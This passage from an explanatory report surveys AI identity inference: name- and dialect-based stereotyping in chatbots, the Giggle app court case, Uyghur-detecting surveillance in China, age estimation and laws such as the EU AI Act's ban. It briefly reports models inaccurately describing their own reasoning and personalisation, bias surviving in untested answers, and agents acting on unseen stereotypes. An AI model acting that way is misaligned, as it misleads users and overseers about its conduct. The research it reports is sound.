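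A chatbot's answers vary even when nothing about the user changes, and some of that variation will look like stereotyping by chance. In one real request, a user asked for projects for "ECE", which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose women got the education answer 60% of the time and men 40%, with engineering the rest of the time. In a random pair of one woman and one man, the woman would get education and the man engineering 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). The reverse would happen 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). The study subtracts the second figure from the first to get a net rate of 20%. If the names made no difference, the net rate would be zero.

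Across random English chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model tested. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks, particularly writing stories, where the older GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. The quality of answers did not differ significantly by gender or race.

A low average is to be expected, because the user's name is irrelevant to most requests. For example, 44 divided by 4 is 11 whether the user is called Melissa or Anthony. But a rate of 0.1% would still mean about a thousand more stereotyped pairs than reversed ones in every million. No single user could detect this pattern, since each sees only their own answers.

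The results for race are less certain. GPT-4o's ratings of gender stereotypes had a correlation of 0.86 with human ratings (1 would be perfect agreement), but for comparisons of Hispanic and white names the correlation was only 0.34. GPT-4o generally found less racial stereotyping than gender stereotyping, with exceptions such as recommending Asian restaurants to people with Asian-sounding names, but it may have missed some stereotyping that people would have noticed. Other companies' models were not substantially better judges overall.

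OpenAI was assessing its own product, and outsiders can't repeat the work on the same private chats. But anyone can use the method, and the researchers reported results unfavorable to the company. For example, stereotype ratings were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when the user had entered it in a profile.

A first name is also a weak cue compared with what people write. The study held each message fixed and changed only the name, so it could not measure the effects of the user's topics or style. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that looked for effects beyond a name. In one, users the model inferred to be men got longer and more detailed answers. In the other, recommendations of neighbourhoods and colleges were less accurate for Black users than for white users when compared with where people actually live and study.

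OpenAI's 0.1% and the roughly 90% in the face experiments differ mostly because the tests measured different things. Lehr and colleagues made models choose between two strangers given only their faces. Eloundou and colleagues measured how often a name changed the answer to an ordinary request. Asking a chatbot to choose between job applicants from their photographs is much closer to the first test than to the second.

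### Dialect without a guess about race

In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models text in African American English and in Standardised American English, without mentioning race, and asked about the writer. The models attached more negative traits to writers of African American English, matched them with less prestigious jobs and convicted them more often in hypothetical trials. When asked openly about Black people, the same models gave much more favourable answers.

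In such a test, the model may have learned to link the dialect itself with low-status work without guessing anyone's race, just as the models in the face experiments linked features of the jaw or brow with competence. If so, an instruction to ignore race would do little to reduce the stereotyping. These models predate 2025, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones.

### What safety training suppresses

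Developers train chatbots to avoid offensive generalisations, with clear effects. Eloundou and colleagues compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards preferred answers, and found that stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times less common afterwards. Before this stage, GPT-4o mini answered the question "What is 44:4" with a ratio of adults to infants for a user called Melissa, and with chromosomes and genetic algorithms for one called Anthony. Afterwards, it gave both users the answer 11.

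Refusals have been less dependable. In 2023, Anthropic's models refused 2.8% of requests to profile Reddit users and Google's refused 10.7%, while Meta's refused none. Staab and colleagues noticed that many of Google's refusals involved comments on sensitive topics such as domestic violence, so a filter for those topics may have caused them, rather than a privacy safeguard.

Lehr and colleagues tested a larger set of extreme accusations on GPT-4o and dropped those it would not answer. Its training evidently blocked some judgements, but it still answered questions about serial killers and human traffickers. They conclude that developers have concentrated on well-known biases, such as race and gender, and have left others in place. The results fit this explanation, since few users complain about bias based on jaw shape, and developers have had little reason to train against it.

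Mahzarin Banaji, who co-wrote the study, goes further in the Association for Psychological Science's *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs*, describing AI as having an implicit system beneath a more presentable one, as people do. A simpler explanation may be enough. Training changes the answers that developers test, and associations learned earlier can survive in answers they haven't tested.

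Asking a model about its own behaviour is a poor way to detect stereotyping. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite earlier research which found that models do not report personalising their answers when asked, and tend to explain their reasoning inaccurately. Indirect tests, which compare what a model does for different people, still find differences in recent models. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 506 everyday decisions that GPT-5.4 agents made differently depending on the race, gender or politics assigned to them. The researchers searched for such differences, so the count is weak evidence of how common they are.

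Indirect tests will matter more as people let agents act for them. Alexander and colleagues describe an AI travel agent that books a flight with two stops because it assumes the user would not pay for a direct one. Users can object to a stereotyped sentence when they read it, but this user would see only the ticket and might never learn that the agent had considered a direct flight.

### Guessing age on purpose

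Some developers want their models to act on a guess about a user's age. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, describes stricter rules for users "known or predicted to be under 18". With these users, the model avoids romantic role-play and is more careful with subjects such as eating disorders, self-harm and age-restricted goods.

There is a good case for this, because teenagers face greater risks in these areas and a child has an obvious reason to lie if a chatbot asks for their age. The drawback is for adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers. If it relied on typical teenage interests, it would make this mistake most often with adults who share them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra follows the rules for teenagers better than its predecessor did, but the reported scores measure the model's behaviour once the rules apply, not how many adults the system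 wrongly treats as children.

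## What harm has identity inference caused, and what limits exist?

A chatbot that mistakes an adult for a teenager may withhold some answers, but other inferences about identity have done more harm. The best-documented harms involve a women-only app in Australia, whose owner must pay damages to a transgender woman, and Chinese police systems that flag Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim Turkic people from the north-western region of Xinjiang. The evidence on age estimation comes mainly from tests, which have found unequal errors but rarely show who was harmed by them. People fear that software will be used to detect sexual orientation from faces, but no such use has been documented so far.

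### The Giggle app

Sall Grover, an Australian screenwriter, launched Giggle in 2020 as a women-only social network. To join, a user took a selfie, which Giggle sent to Kairos, one of the companies in the 2018 re-audit of gender classifiers. On its website, Giggle called the method "Bio-Science, not pseudo-science like phrenology", as The Verge's *This girls-only app uses AI to screen a user’s gender* (2020) reported. Giggle also warned on the site that trans girls would have trouble getting verified. Grover said trans women she had worked with thought it better to admit the flaw.

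The software admitted anyone it classified as female with at least 95% certainty, according to Business Insider's *A social media app just for 'females' intentionally excludes trans women* (2022). People it rejected could try again with another picture. One transgender woman from California said she and her friends found the filter easy to pass, though it sometimes took a few attempts. Grover had at first let trans women use the app but later decided to exclude them.

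Some women of colour also seem to have had trouble joining Giggle. *‘Female only’ app criticised as ‘transphobic’ and ‘racist’* (Ritschel, 2022) quotes a reviewer who wrote that the app had failed to recognise her because, as a Black woman, she did not fit a white stereotype of beauty. Grover replied that such reviews came from males whom Giggle had turned away, and that women of every race used the app. Neither side published rejection rates, and the fact that some Black women used Giggle doesn't show that the software rejected Black and white women equally often.

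The complaint is plausible. Kairos's classifier mislabelled 22.5% of the darker-skinned women in the re-audit, and requiring 95% certainty would normally reject more women than relying on its ordinary label. But Kairos said it had changed its algorithm since then, and nobody appears to have tested the version that Giggle used.

Courts have examined only one exclusion in detail, and in that case the software had admitted the user. Roxanne Tickle, a transgender woman, uploaded a selfie in February 2021 and used the Giggle app for several months, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026). Grover testified that Giggle had set the software below its maximum reliability so that it would err towards admitting people. Someone at Giggle, probably Grover, later reviewed the accepted photographs and blocked Tickle. JURIST's *Australia judge awards transgender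 woman $10k for gender discrimination claim* (2024) reports that Grover said she had looked at the selfie and "saw a man", and that the software had made a mistake "that I rectified". According to the judgment, however, she did not specifically remember carrying out the review.

Grover and Giggle argued that only a person's sex at birth makes them a man or a woman, and that the app was a lawful measure to promote women's equality. In 2024 the trial judge found that they had discriminated indirectly, by imposing a condition that put transgender women at a disadvantage, and awarded Tickle A$10,000. In May 2026 three appeal judges found direct discrimination and raised the award to A$20,000, including A$8,000 in aggravated damages.

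The two rulings differed partly over whether direct discrimination required Grover to know that Tickle was transgender. The trial judge thought it did, and found no proof that Grover knew this when she blocked Tickle. The appeal judges held that Grover did not need to know, and that it was enough that she had excluded Tickle because of Tickle's gender-related appearance.

On 10 September 2026, Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal. Law and Religion Australia's *Routine name check of transgender person unlawful* (2026) explains that such a refusal sets no precedent, but the appeal ruling still binds lower federal courts. The post also says that the ruling was wrong and that parliament should change the law.

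The appeal judges' reasoning could matter for automated checks too. A gender classifier uses only appearance and has no information about whether someone is transgender. Under the judges' reasoning, a company whose software excluded transgender women probably could not use that lack of information as a defence. A court would still have to decide how the rule applies when no person looked at the picture, and Australian law exempts some single-sex services.

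At Giggle, human review made access harder, although developers often propose it as a safeguard against a classifier's mistakes. The reviewer judged faces in selfies, as the software did, but applied a stricter standard, and a substantial number of people whom the software had accepted lost access as a result. Grover said that many men had tried to join, but the court could not tell how many of the people she meant were transgender women. The same method could also have excluded women whose sex at birth was female but whose faces looked masculine to the reviewer.

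### Software that flags Uyghur faces

Evidence of ethnicity detection in China comes largely from procurement records, manuals and technical standards. IPVM, an American company that researches the surveillance industry, found many of these documents. *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (Healy, 2021), by IPVM's government director, describes software that uses facial features to classify people in pictures or videos as Uyghur or not. Companies often market it as an addition to face recognition, but building it requires separate work, including collecting perhaps thousands of faces that people have labelled as Uyghur.

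A draft Chinese police standard from 2017 listed "Ethnicity recognition: (Uyghur/Non-Uyghur)" as a desired function. China never published that draft. A national standard from the same year named no group but called for systems that detect ethnicity and skin colour. Public tenders for projects in Jiangsu, Gansu and Guangxi, all outside Xinjiang, called for software that could pick out Uyghurs.

The categories reflected what the police wanted to know. A 2020 developer kit from the surveillance company Tiandy offered four results for race: "yellow", "black", "white" and "the Uyghurs". A 2018 patent application from Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences described a system that could label people only as Han (China's majority group) or Uyghur, so it could not correctly label a Kazakh or Tibetan passer-by.

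These documents differ in how much they prove. A patent shows only that a company thought of a function, and a manual shows only that the company offered one. In January 2018 Huawei and Megvii, the company behind Face++, tested Megvii's software on Huawei's equipment and recorded that its "Uyghur alarm" had passed. IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) reports Huawei's response that this was "simply a test" with no real-world use. Megvii said its products were not designed to target ethnic groups, but would not discuss the document on the record. China's foreign ministry called the story "purely slander" and denied that the country's use of facial recognition targeted any ethnic group.

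The test report did not list where the software was installed, so Huawei's reply may be accurate for that combination of products. The ministry's broader denial is hard to reconcile with the tenders.

Police in one central Chinese city used facial recognition to check whether residents were Uyghur 500,000 times in a month, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Hong Kong Free Press' *Authorities using facial recognition tech track Uighur Muslims across China* (2019). Gizmodo's *‘Automated Racism’* reported these checks as 500,000 identifications of Uyghurs, which is a much larger claim. It also described a database with a "rec_uygur" tag that had flagged 2,834 sightings.

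Nobody has published reliable error rates for these systems, but many alarms could be false because Uyghurs are likely to be a small share of the people checked. Suppose that 500 of the 500,000 checks involved Uyghurs, and that the software labelled 95% of Uyghurs and 95% of everyone else correctly. It would raise 475 correct alarms and about 25,000 false ones. The false alarms would probably fall most often on people from other minorities who resemble the Uyghurs in the training data.

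An alarm that alerts police whenever a classifier labels someone Uyghur makes group membership a reason for suspicion, without evidence about the person. The stereotyping is in how people are treated once they are labeled. A more accurate classifier would not make the practice fair, because it would subject more Uyghurs to the same treatment.

It is harder to show what happened to particular people because of these labels. Zuhre, a Uyghur woman now in Turkey, told The China Project (*Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips*, 2023) that she had feared setting off the face recognition cameras around friends' apartment buildings when she visited. Police had arrested members of her extended family, and her husband received a 20-year sentence. But her account does not show that a guess about ethnicity led to any of the arrests. Police in Xinjiang also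 used face recognition, phone data and checkpoints. Chinese identity cards state the holder's ethnicity, so police gain little from guessing the ethnicity of someone they have already identified. Ethnicity detection is most useful when police don't know who is on camera, which may be why cities far from Xinjiang wanted it.

### Company denials and later contracts

Dahua, a large camera maker, denied selling an "ethnicity-focused recognition function" after analysts found one in its code. But Biometric Update's *Investigation reveals Dahua biometric systems sent ethnicity warnings to Chinese police* reports that company documents from 2019 offered police "real-time Uyghur warnings".

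Its larger rival Hikvision admitted that it had once offered minority recognition but said an update had removed it, according to Biometric Update's *Hikvision claims to have phased out minority recognition in biometric surveillance software*. In December 2022, five months after Hikvision repeated that claim, a county in Hainan awarded a $6 million contract that specified Hikvision products with Uyghur detection. The China Project later corrected its article on the contract to say that Hikvision did not receive it directly. Officials may have copied an old product description, but the contract still gives reason to doubt that Hikvision had removed the function.

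Hikvision hired Pierre-Richard Prosper, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, to review its work in Xinjiang. Axios' *Hikvision internal review found contracts targeted Uyghurs* (2023) describes a recording in which Prosper says the language of one contract "identified Uyghurs" as a group. The United States put Hikvision and Megvii on a trade blacklist in 2019. Hikvision and Dahua cancelled contracts in Xinjiang in late 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Dahua distances itself from Xinjiang biometric surveillance by cancelling contracts*, but the cancellations would not affect tenders in other provinces.

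Kondi (2026), in *Monitoring the Frontier*, analysed government procurement records from Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, and found that police bureaus were the main buyers of surveillance equipment and were acquiring biometric systems that use AI. Tatlow and Feng (2026) report in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* that one term in these records was "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm". The term suggests that some buyers wanted to flag everyone outside the Han majority, not only Uyghurs. Because the records run from 2013 to January 2026, the term alone doesn't show that police were still buying such alarms in 2026. Kondi also found that China's growing domestic industry limits what foreign sanctions can achieve.

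### Age estimates

Age estimation is now probably the most common form of identity inference used to decide what a person may do. Websites and shops use it to keep children from adult content, alcohol or conversations with strangers. NIST tested six age estimators in 2024 and found that errors were almost always larger on women's faces than on men's. Accuracy also varied with age, region of birth and image quality, and no estimator was best for every group.

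Small errors can have large effects near a threshold. Suppose a shop sells alcohol without further checks to anyone whose estimated age is at least 25, and the estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. If the estimates are right on average, about 25% of 27-year-olds will have to show ID. If the software underestimates one group's ages by an average of two years, 50% of that group's 27-year-olds will have to. Overestimating a group's ages would let more of its children buy alcohol. The extra check is an inconvenience for most adults, but it can exclude people who have no passport or driving licence.

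Individual complaints are easier to find than proof of harm to a group. In January 2026, the gaming platform Roblox began requiring age checks for chat, mostly by estimating age from users' faces. WIRED reported that the system had classified some adults as teenagers and some children as adults. Roblox said some parents had taken the check for their children. Such reports show that the checks make consequential mistakes, but not that these mistakes are more common among women or any ethnic group.

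Errors could do more harm at borders. The British government announced in July 2025 that it planned to use facial age estimation when asylum seekers' ages were in dispute, and hoped to introduce it during 2026 after further testing. The minister responsible called it the most cost-effective option. If officials relied on an estimate that was too high, they could place a child in adult accommodation or detention. People who have lived through war or a dangerous journey may look older than people of the same age in the training data, so average error rates from ordinary photographs could understate the errors for asylum seekers.

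### Wrongful arrests and face recognition

Most of the known wrongful arrests cited as harms of biased facial analysis involve face recognition, which searches a gallery of photographs for a particular person. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in January 2020 after software matched a blurry image of a shoplifter to his old driving licence photograph. They held him for about 30 hours for a theft he had not committed. The software did not need to guess his race, gender or any other trait, and a classifier that labelled both men's traits correctly would not have prevented the mistake.

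Race may still have affected the outcome, since NIST has found that many recognition algorithms misidentify people from some groups more often than others. But a ban on inferring race would not have helped Williams. In its 2024 settlement with him, Detroit instead agreed that its police would not arrest anyone based on a match alone.

### Detecting sexual orientation

No deployed system that detects sexual orientation from faces appears to have been documented. Wang and Kosinski presented their classifier as a warning about what governments and companies might do. The warning may prove right, but it is not evidence that anyone has done it.

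The lack of evidence isn't conclusive, because a security service would have reason to hide such a system. But Uyghur detection also served a secretive state, and it left traces in tenders, manuals and companies' websites, while nothing comparable seems to have surfaced for sexual orientation. Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that security forces in several countries in the Middle East and North Africa had found gay and transgender people through dating apps, social media and phone searches. These methods give police messages and photographs they can use in court, so a guess from a face might add little.

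### What Google and Microsoft withdrew

Google told developers in February 2020 that its Cloud Vision service would label people in pictures "person" instead of "man" or "woman". Google said it was making the change because appearance does not reveal a person's gender and because its AI principles called for avoiding unfair bias.

Microsoft went further in June 2022, announcing that its Face service would stop inferring gender, age, emotion, smiles, facial hair, hair and make-up. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers had until June 2023. The company cited the risk that customers would use these functions to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. It kept some of the functions for controlled uses such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind people.

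Microsoft had nearly closed the gap in its gender classifier's error rates between groups by 2018, so unequal error can't have been its only concern when it dropped gender labels. It also dropped labels for hair and make-up, which some researchers had suggested as a more honest replacement for gender.

These withdrawals removed convenient products, but companies can still sell models that infer gender. Amazon kept selling gender labels, while advising customers not to use them to determine anyone's gender identity or to make decisions about people's rights or access to services. Google's later general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled faces male or female with high accuracy when Elobaid asked it to.

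### The European ban

Article 5(1)(g) of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans systems that "categorise individually natural persons based on their biometric data" to infer their race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban covers selling such a system in the EU, putting it into service for this purpose, and using it there. It applies no matter how accurate the system is.

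The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and the rules on fines followed that August. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline to name the authorities that would enforce the Act, and no fine for violating the ban appears to have been made public.

The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. One example of a prohibited system analyses photographs on a social network, guesses users' sexual orientation and shows them advertisements based on that guess. Under the guidelines, the word "individually" means that the ban does not cover a system that describes a group as a whole without categorising its members. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the clause differently.

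There are several exceptions. Developers may label or filter lawfully acquired biometric data, for example to check whether a training set includes enough people from each ethnic group. An audit like Gender Shades could continue even if it used race labels. The definition of biometric categorisation also excludes functions that are a minor and technically necessary part of another service, such as a filter that lets a shopper try on glasses on screen. The Act as a whole does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

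The exception for police is less clear. It permits "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Read broadly, this might let police sort their pictures by apparent race, but the Act's preamble gives the milder example of sorting images by hair or eye colour, which suggests a narrower reading. A live alarm for people of a certain race would be hard to describe as sorting a dataset, but a search through stored pictures is less clear-cut.

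### What the ban leaves out

The ban depends on both the trait and the kind of data, so it covers only some of the systems in this debate.

| Inference | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Sexual orientation from a face or voice | Yes |
| Race from a face | Yes, apart from the exceptions |
| Gender or age from a face | No |
| Sexual orientation from posts or "Likes" | Generally no |
| Race from a name or writing style | Generally no |

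The clause names race but not ethnicity, whereas EU data protection law names both. A seller of a system that detects Uyghurs might therefore argue that the ban does not cover it. That argument would probably fail, since discrimination law often treats ethnic origin as part of race. The ban also does not seem to stop a European company from developing such a system solely for export.

Gender and age checks, including ones like Giggle's, remain legal, although discrimination law may restrict how a company uses the results. The AI Act classes systems that infer other sensitive or protected attributes from biometric data as high-risk, so they must meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

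Text falls outside the ban because the Act defines biometric data by physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or a way of walking. A chatbot that infers a user's religion from a question about recipes does not normally use biometric data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation fills part of this gap by restricting the processing of data that reveals ethnic origin, beliefs or sexual orientation. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that this includes data from which someone could deduce such a trait indirectly, in a case about a Lithuanian rule that required officials to publish the name of their spouse or partner.

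However, data protection law allows exceptions, including explicit consent, and regulators can enforce it only if they know an inference took place. A model that recommends different neighbourhoods to users based on their inferred race may leave no record of that inference.

### Illinois and China

Illinois has one of the strongest biometric privacy laws in the United States, but the law regulates collection more than inference. The 2008 act requires a private company to inform people and get their written consent before it collects a scan of their face geometry, and people can sue if it does not. A company that has consent may still guess their gender or race, subject to other laws. The act doesn't cover state and local government agencies, so it would not stop the police from using an ethnicity detector.

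China's internet regulator has considered a rule closer to the European one. A draft from August 2023 would have barred organisations from using facial recognition to analyse people's race, ethnicity or religion, among other traits. It allowed exceptions for people who gave separate consent, for emergencies, and for national and public security. The security exception would probably have covered the police systems that flag Uyghurs.

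## How do agents adapt to a user's culture, and what is the objection?

Few of these laws would stop a chatbot from guessing a user's culture from ordinary text and changing its manner to match. Many designers would like agents to do this. Even an agent that treats everyone alike has a manner, which usually reflects the people who built it.

In the position paper *Cultural Incongruencies in Artificial Intelligence*, Prabhakaran, Qadri and Hutchinson (2022) argue that AI systems take on a culture through their training data and developers' decisions, such as which labels to use, and that this causes problems when users live by a different one. A vision system may not recognise a woomera, an Australian spear-thrower, and a pedestrian detector trained on Western streets may fail in cities where people cross the road differently. A system may also apply its makers' categories to people who don't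 use them, or mix words that a community holds sacred with ones it considers profane. The paper also lists cultural erasure, which happens when a system leaves a culture out or reduces it to a caricature. An image generator does this if it draws a mosque whenever someone asks it to symbolise Islam.

Adaptation could make erasure worse, because an agent can adapt to a caricature of a user's culture. Prabhakaran and colleagues doubt that culture can easily be encoded in software, because culture keeps changing. They leave open whether culturally aware AI is a desirable goal.

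An experiment from 2000 illustrates the problem with defaults. Katherine Isbister and colleagues built a cartoon dog that listened to conversations between American and Japanese students and suggested a safe topic whenever it detected a long silence. According to *Developing Enculturated Agents* (Rehm, 2010), the dog worked as expected for the Americans but had nearly the opposite effect on the Japanese students. One possible reason is that the designers treated silence as awkward, while Japanese speakers tend to mind pauses less, so the dog may have seemed to interrupt. This is a guess, and the dog's English or its order of topics might also have favoured the Americans.

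### Hand-written rules and Hofstede's dimensions

The oldest method is to write rules for each culture and apply the set that matches the user. Rehm reviewed systems of this kind, mostly virtual characters that talk and gesture. Many relied on the work of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who compared countries using surveys of IBM employees from the late 1960s and early 1970s. In his theory, each country has a score on each of several dimensions, five of which Rehm uses.

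| Dimension | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Power distance | How far people accept unequal power |
| Individualism | Whether people put themselves or their group first |
| Masculinity | How much a society values competition over care |
| Uncertainty avoidance | How uncomfortable people are with the unpredictable |
| Long-term orientation | Whether people favour future rewards over tradition and the present |

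The scores appeal to programmers because they turn a culture into five numbers, which rules can link to behaviour. But the rules can conflict. High power distance predicts that people will stand further apart when they talk, and collectivism (the opposite of individualism) predicts that they will stand closer together. Japan scores as both hierarchical and collectivist. A designer could average the two distances or let one dimension override the other. Rehm prefers to vary the distance by situation, so that the character stands further from a superior and closer to a friend. That seems right, but a designer can't work out the exact distances from the country scores alone, so someone has to observe how people behave.

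Designers often lack such observations and fill the gaps with whatever data they have. A team led by Dusan Jan designed characters to have American, Mexican and Arab manners. It treated Lebanon, Morocco, Qatar and several other countries as a single Arab culture. The team found no data on how Arabs take turns in conversation, so its Arab characters stood at Arab distances but took turns like Americans, a combination that may not exist anywhere.

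In most of these systems, a developer decides the user's culture in advance, usually by nationality. Rehm and colleagues in Germany and Japan tried to make an agent infer it from the user's gestures. They recorded people in both countries meeting a stranger, negotiating, and talking to someone of higher status, with about 25 minutes of video per person. They then built a network of probabilities linking positions on Hofstede's cultural dimensions to behaviour such as the speed and size of gestures. The agent observes how the user moves, infers the most likely position on each dimension, and uses those positions to set its own behaviour. For example, it might have a 70% chance of speaking loudly, a 29% chance of speaking at medium volume, and a 1% chance of speaking softly.

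An agent that infers culture from gestures can misjudge its users. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of Italians and 20% of Germans make large gestures, and that the agent meets equal numbers of each. The probability that someone who makes large gestures is Italian is then 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. If the agent treats everyone who makes large gestures as Italian, one in four of those people will be German. The agent may also change its volume and distance to suit Italians, although it has observed only the user's gestures.

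The network does have an advantage over a rule based on nationality, because it responds to how a German who moves like an Italian actually moves. Rehm acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether such a user would find this irritating.

A later European and Japanese project, CARESSES, built robots to care for older people. Its designers stored assumptions about each culture as probabilities, so the robot still started with stereotypes but could revise them as it learned about the person. For example, it might begin by assuming that an English resident probably takes milk in tea, and drop that assumption when the resident asks for lemon.

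### Learning a group's values from its behaviour

Developers can let software watch people and work out what they seem to value, instead of writing rules. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the developer supplies a reward, a number for how good each outcome is, and the software looks for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it.

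Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, tried this with 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. Each played a cooking game beside a computer-controlled chef who had to walk further to fetch onions. Players could leave an onion on a counter between the two kitchens, which helped the other chef but took them extra time. In the first one-minute round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14.

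The method assumes that the probability of an action with total reward *R* is proportional to e^R. Of the 2,958 trips in which players carried an onion, they ended 476 by sharing it and 2,482 by cooking it themselves. If each trip were a simple choice between the two, the reward for sharing would have to be about 1.65 lower than the reward for cooking, because e^(−1.65) is 0.19, the ratio of 476 to 2,482. The actual model was more detailed, using 18 numbers to describe the state of the kitchen, including whether an onion lay on the shared counter, so that it could apply the learned values to kitchens with a different layout. In all six new layouts, the agent trained on Latino players assigned a higher value to sharing than the agent trained on White players did.

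The players stated their group and the researchers trained a separate agent for each group, so these agents never had to infer anyone's culture. An agent deployed in a community would presumably learn from the people around it and treat newcomers the same way.

Averaging can introduce a stereotype. The simplified calculation would give the same reward whether every player shared one onion in six or one player in six shared every onion. The real players varied so widely that the standard deviations, 0.28 for Latino players and 0.21 for White players, were larger than the averages. Since nobody can share fewer than zero onions, a minority of generous players probably raised both figures. Race, gender, age and politics together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing.

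Events during the game also affected how much players shared. Players who received help in the second round shared about twice as much in the third, while the difference between Latino and White players was statistically significant only in the first. The other chef's recent behavior might therefore be a better predictor of sharing than the player's ethnicity.

### When a true average describes few people

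The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from figures that describe only their group. Hofstede warned against using country scores this way, but an agent that chooses its manner based on a user's nationality always does so.

Suppose that 100 people in a country say how formally they want a stranger to address them, from 0 (like a friend) to 100 (with full titles). Forty-five people answer 90 and fifty-five answer 30, so the average is 57. If the average in the neighbouring country is 40, people in the first country do prefer more formality on average. But an agent that is formal with everyone there will displease 55 of the 100 people, and an agent set to 57 will suit nobody.

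More detailed categories might help. If most of the people who answered 90 are over 60, an agent with access to users' ages will make fewer mistakes. But some older people will still prefer a casual manner, and adding region, class and religion to the profile won't identify which ones. Rehm describes a similar complaint by the researcher Zsófia Ruttkay, that no system will ever interact with the average Japanese person, only with someone like a fisherman from Hokkaido or a professor from Tokyo.

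A correlation between groups can be reversed among individuals. In 1950 the sociologist William Robinson showed that American states with more immigrants tended to have higher literacy, although immigrants were less likely than other Americans to be literate. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where literacy was already high. Likewise, even if people in collectivist countries stand closer together, the more collectivist people within each country may not.

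An agent that uses nationality to estimate a user's values may also be relying on a poor substitute for them. In 2021 Marchesi, Roselli and Wykowska found that people with more collectivist values were more willing to include a robot in a ball-tossing game, but that nationality did not predict this.

### Putting the user's background in the prompt

Language models have made cultural adaptation much easier. A developer can add one sentence to the prompt, such as "The user is a 34-year-old woman from Saudi Arabia", instead of collecting videos or writing rules about how far apart people stand. The model draws on its training for the rest.

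An agent may get information about a user's culture from a registration form, a phone's language setting or something the user said earlier. How reliable that information is depends on the source. A phone set to Arabic, for example, could belong to a Lebanese Christian in Berlin or to a Dutch student of the language. If the prompt contains none of this information, the model may still guess from indirect cues, as the small models that Neplenbroek and colleagues tested seemed to do.

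Even a correct profile doesn't show whether the user's background matters to the request. If the woman from Saudi Arabia asks how to prepare for a job interview, she may want advice about Saudi employers, or she may be applying to a bank in Toronto. The model may use her nationality just because it appears in the prompt.

Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *HiCAP*, tested the effect of explicitly naming a culture to a model that could already infer one. They compared the personality traits expressed in the model's answers with those typical of six countries. Naming the culture made the expressed traits more similar to the typical ones, with the largest improvements for South Africa, India and Saudi Arabia. The improvement for the United States was smaller, possibly because the model's answers already resembled American ones.

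This is useful evidence that a default can favour one culture. The measure is better than a comparison of averages because it covers whole distributions of traits. But a model can match a population's distribution and still be wrong about every individual. If half of a country's people drink tea and half drink coffee, an agent that gives every tea drinker coffee and every coffee drinker tea matches the distribution exactly.

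### Systems that supply social norms

Two systems from 2026 use norms, meaning expectations about how to behave in a given situation. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two language models. The first lists any norms that seem relevant, based on the request and its cultural context. The second answers the request, taking those norms into account. In the paper's example, a user asks for advice about sunscreen, and the second model adds recommendations about culturally appropriate clothing.

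To train the first model, the researchers used 610 norms from 124 countries and regions, an average of about five each. They turned these into scenarios in which someone was about to act, had followed the norm or had broken it. On one set of questions, the share of answers containing at least one norm from a reference list rose from 52% to 77%. On average, about 53% of the normative claims in an answer matched the list, up from 32%. Unmatched claims could still be correct, since the list may have omitted valid practices. An AI judge produced these figures, and two people who checked 50 of the scenarios found a similar improvement.

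Zhang and colleagues' system takes the culture from the request or its context. A stereotype can enter when the first model writes down a norm for that culture. "Many people there cover their shoulders" can easily become "cover your shoulders", which turns a common practice into an obligation. The researchers warn of this and recommend letting users reject a norm. Their design would make that fairly easy, because the norm is written as a sentence that someone could read. However, the system doesn't measure its confidence in a norm and can't resolve conflicts between norms.

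*CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a reward model to score answers for cultural appropriateness. The model learns from preferences between pairs of answers to the same question. If one answer scores *d* points more than the other, the model assigns a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d)) that it is the better one, and training adjusts the scores to fit the preferences in the data. Developers can then use the scores to train a chatbot.

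Each scenario names a culture, so this system doesn't have to infer one. In one scenario, a German worker receives a farewell gift from colleagues, and the culturally appropriate response is to open it in front of them. General-purpose reward models gave a higher score to an equally polite answer in which the worker thanks everyone and opens the gift later in private. The new reward model gave a higher score to opening it straight away. This is an improvement for a user who is new to Germany and wants to know what colleagues expect.

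The way the researchers selected scenarios may teach the chatbot to apply norms too readily. They kept a scenario only if another model could identify the intended norm from the context and propose an action that agreed with it. The data therefore contains few, if any, cases where someone has a good reason not to follow the norm. For example, a worker who hates being watched, or who suspects the gift is an embarrassing joke, might be right to wait. Yuan and colleagues caution against using their models to stereotype individuals, but this warning doesn't affect how answers are scored.

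### Adding personality to culture

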